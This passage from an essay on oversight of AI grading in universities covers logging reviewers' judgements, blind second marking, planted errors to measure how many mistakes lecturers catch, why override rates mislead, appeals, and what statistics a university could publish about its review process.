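These requested changes might make the job more bearable, which matters because a bored reviewer is unlikely to stay attentive. It's unclear whether they would help reviewers catch more errors, because nobody counted the errors participants found in the workshops or reviewed marks with the software they had designed. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI could increase bias even if reviewers enjoy working with it. Removing the accept button would also change the kind of oversight, because students can no longer assume that a lecturer looked at their mark if a single click releases them all.

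The strategy that participants found most meaningful, looking for students just below the pass mark, also misses some errors. It helps those students, but a lecturer who uses only this strategy won't find the marks that the AI set too high.

### Logs and blind second marking

A university can see how an AI's mark changed a lecturer's only if it logs her first judgement, the AI's output and her final decision. Ordinary records usually contain only the AI's mark and the final mark. If a lecturer first gave an essay 62, then lowered her mark to 52 after seeing the AI's 48, those records would show only the 48 and the 52, and she would seem to have corrected the AI upwards.

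If a university knew the correct marks for a sample of scripts, it could use such a log to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance ratios. It could also ask lecturers how confident they are in their first and final marks, as the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did with people's predictions.

The university also needs to check the marks it releases. After the review, a second examiner can mark a random sample of scripts without seeing the AI's mark or the lecturer's. In the exam with an 8% error rate, a random sample of 200 scripts would contain about 184 correct AI marks, which is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well, but only about 16 wrong ones, which is too few to estimate the hit rate.

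The second examiner can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that human markers of essays agreed very poorly with each other. An AI marked the same essays about 14 marks lower on average. After the researchers gave it five example essays, its average was close to the humans', but it could have learned only which marks are common, not which essays are good. So a university shouldn't treat every disagreement as the lecturer's error, or similar averages as proof that the marks are right. A panel should settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements in case both examiners made the same mistake.

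### Planting known errors

The university needs more wrong marks to estimate the hit rate, and it can plant them. Exam boards in England and Wales use a similar method to monitor examiners. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, explains that boards slip answers with agreed marks, called seeds, into examiners' work, typically at a rate of about 5%. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners agree the right mark for each seed and how far an examiner may depart from it.

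Exam boards test how well examiners mark by hiding the agreed mark from them. A university testing how well lecturers review AI marks would instead show them a wrong mark and say it came from the AI. It would have to replace the planted marks before releasing results. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because almost anyone would notice something like full marks for a blank page.

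Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a recent experiment in which researchers showed more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a deliberately wrong grade for a student's work. The grade was always five out of ten, PsyPost reports, but some of the work deserved an eight and some a two. A checklist showed which parts of the answer were right. Some teachers believed that an AI had given the grade, and others that a fellow teacher had. When the grade was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' final grade and the deserved one was 22% larger among those who believed an AI had given the original grade, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. A university should therefore plant both marks that are too low and marks that are too high, and count them separately.

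Suppose a lecturer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. A university that requires reviewers to catch at least 70% can't tell from this result whether she meets the standard. A lecturer who normally catches 75% of errors would catch 12 or fewer about 10% of the time, and one who normally catches 45% would catch 12 or more about 13% of the time.

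Twenty planted errors are too few to certify a reviewer, though they can reveal a very poor one. If a lecturer caught only four, the interval for their catch rate would be about 8% to 42%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 60% would take about 92 planted errors, which is a lot for one person. Testing the arrangement as a whole is easier. If ten lecturers each reviewed 20 planted errors and caught 120 of the 200, the interval for their average catch rate would be about 53% to 67%.

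The result may still be too optimistic. Twenty planted errors in 1,000 scripts raise the share of wrong marks from 8% to about 10%, and people are more likely to notice an error when errors are more common. Lecturers who know about the test may also take more care than usual, although this is a benefit if the university runs the test every year. The hit rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a lecturer who changes every mark will catch all 20 errors.

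### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Universities may prefer to count overrides because they already have the data. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials using RisCanvi disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be deferring blindly, but these figures don't establish that, because the 3.2% covers all of the system's ratings while the 18% covers only the prisoners rated as high-risk. If most prisoners get a low rating and most of those ratings are sound, officials would have good reason to agree with the system most of the time.

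If *p* is the share of the AI's marks that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The university knows only the left-hand side, and very different reviews can produce the same figure. In each of these, a lecturer changes 60 of 1,000 marks and always replaces a wrong mark with the right one:

| | Wrong AI marks | Corrected | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong marks released |
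|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer | 80 | 48 | 12 | 44 |
| Poor reviewer | 80 | 8 | 52 | 124 |
| Poor reviewer, better AI | 20 | 12 | 48 | 56 |

A target for overrides would make the override rate even less informative. If a university expected lecturers to change at least 5% of marks, they could meet the target by adding one point to 50 of every 1,000 essays.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If a department's rate falls from 6% to 1% in a year, the AI may have improved or the lecturers may have stopped reading its output. Planting a few errors would help to show which.

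### Appeals as a second check

Appeals bring in the student, who knows what she meant and has a reason to check her mark closely. The chance to appeal also makes decisions seem fairer. UK government guidance for schools and colleges, *Marking and moderation*, already says they should offer something similar by letting students request a review of marking done by their own teachers.

The lecturer who approved a mark shouldn't decide the appeal against it, since she might be reluctant to admit a mistake. Another lecturer in the same subject could read the script and the student's argument. He should write down a mark before he sees the AI's mark or the first lecturer's. Many people in the Spanish experiments gave up a correct judgement after they saw the AI's wrong one, so he should have to give a reason for changing his mark afterwards, such as a missing page that the AI or the first lecturer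 had noticed.

The student should see the AI's mark and comments before she appeals, because she can't dispute a reason she doesn't know. In a misconduct case, the AI's output may be part of the accusation, so the person hearing the appeal will have to consider it eventually, but he can still look at the student's drafts and notes first.

Appeals, like meetings about disputed marks, favour confident students. A student who is the first in her family to attend university may be less sure that appealing is acceptable. If an appeal can lower a mark, cautious students will have another reason not to make one. Universities could make appeals easier by putting a link next to each mark and asking for two sentences rather than a formal letter.

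Even a generous appeals system will miss most errors. Suppose 40 of the AI's 80 wrong marks are too high and 40 are too low, and the lecturer corrects none of them. If half of the students whose marks are too low notice the problem, and half of those appeal, the university will learn of ten errors. It will almost never learn of the marks that are too high.

AI graders seem to make a lot of small errors. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a test on handwritten university exams, the AI's marks were on average 0.68 higher than the human marker's. That difference matters little to most students, but it can decide the result for those near a grade boundary.

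Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays in which the AI tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Both errors could easily go unnoticed because students might not appeal. Weaker students would be pleased with their marks, and a strong student who got 74 instead of 82 might still have the top grade. A university with few appeals could then conclude that its marks were accurate when they had become much worse at distinguishing good work from bad.

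Because so few errors lead to an appeal, the university should use each successful appeal to look for similar errors. If a student shows that the AI misgraded a valid but unusual proof, someone should check every script with that kind of proof, including those of students who didn't appeal.

### What a university could publish

A statement that "a lecturer reviews every mark" doesn't let students distinguish a careful review from a ten-second one. The university could add the facts that would help them:

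- what the lecturer saw and in what order, and whether she could change the mark
- how many scripts each lecturer reviewed, and the typical time per script
- how many AI marks and how many released marks were wrong in a blind sample
- how many planted errors lecturers caught, and how many correct marks they changed
- how many students appealed, and how many marks went up or down
- which version of the AI system the results apply to

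Ofqual has already published figures like these. Its *Marking consistency metrics an update* reports the probability that a student gets the "definitive" grade, meaning the one that senior examiners' marks would lead to.

A hypothetical notice might report that lecturers spent a median of four minutes on each script, caught 120 of 200 planted errors, and reduced wrong marks in a blind sample of 200 from 16 to 11. A student could see from this that the review catches many errors but also misses many.

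The university should also state in the notice how certain the improvement is. If lecturers corrected nine wrong marks in the sample and changed four correct marks to wrong ones, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if both kinds of change were equally likely. The university would need a larger sample, or several years of results, before claiming that the review makes marks more accurate.

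A department could make its figures look better by planting only obvious errors. Exam boards have less choice over what they report, because Ofqual collects data from their live monitoring. In its guide for boards, *Quality of marking*, Ofqual asks them to include every attempt when an examiner has marked the same seed more than once. A university could let an external examiner choose the planted errors and give student representatives the anonymised results.
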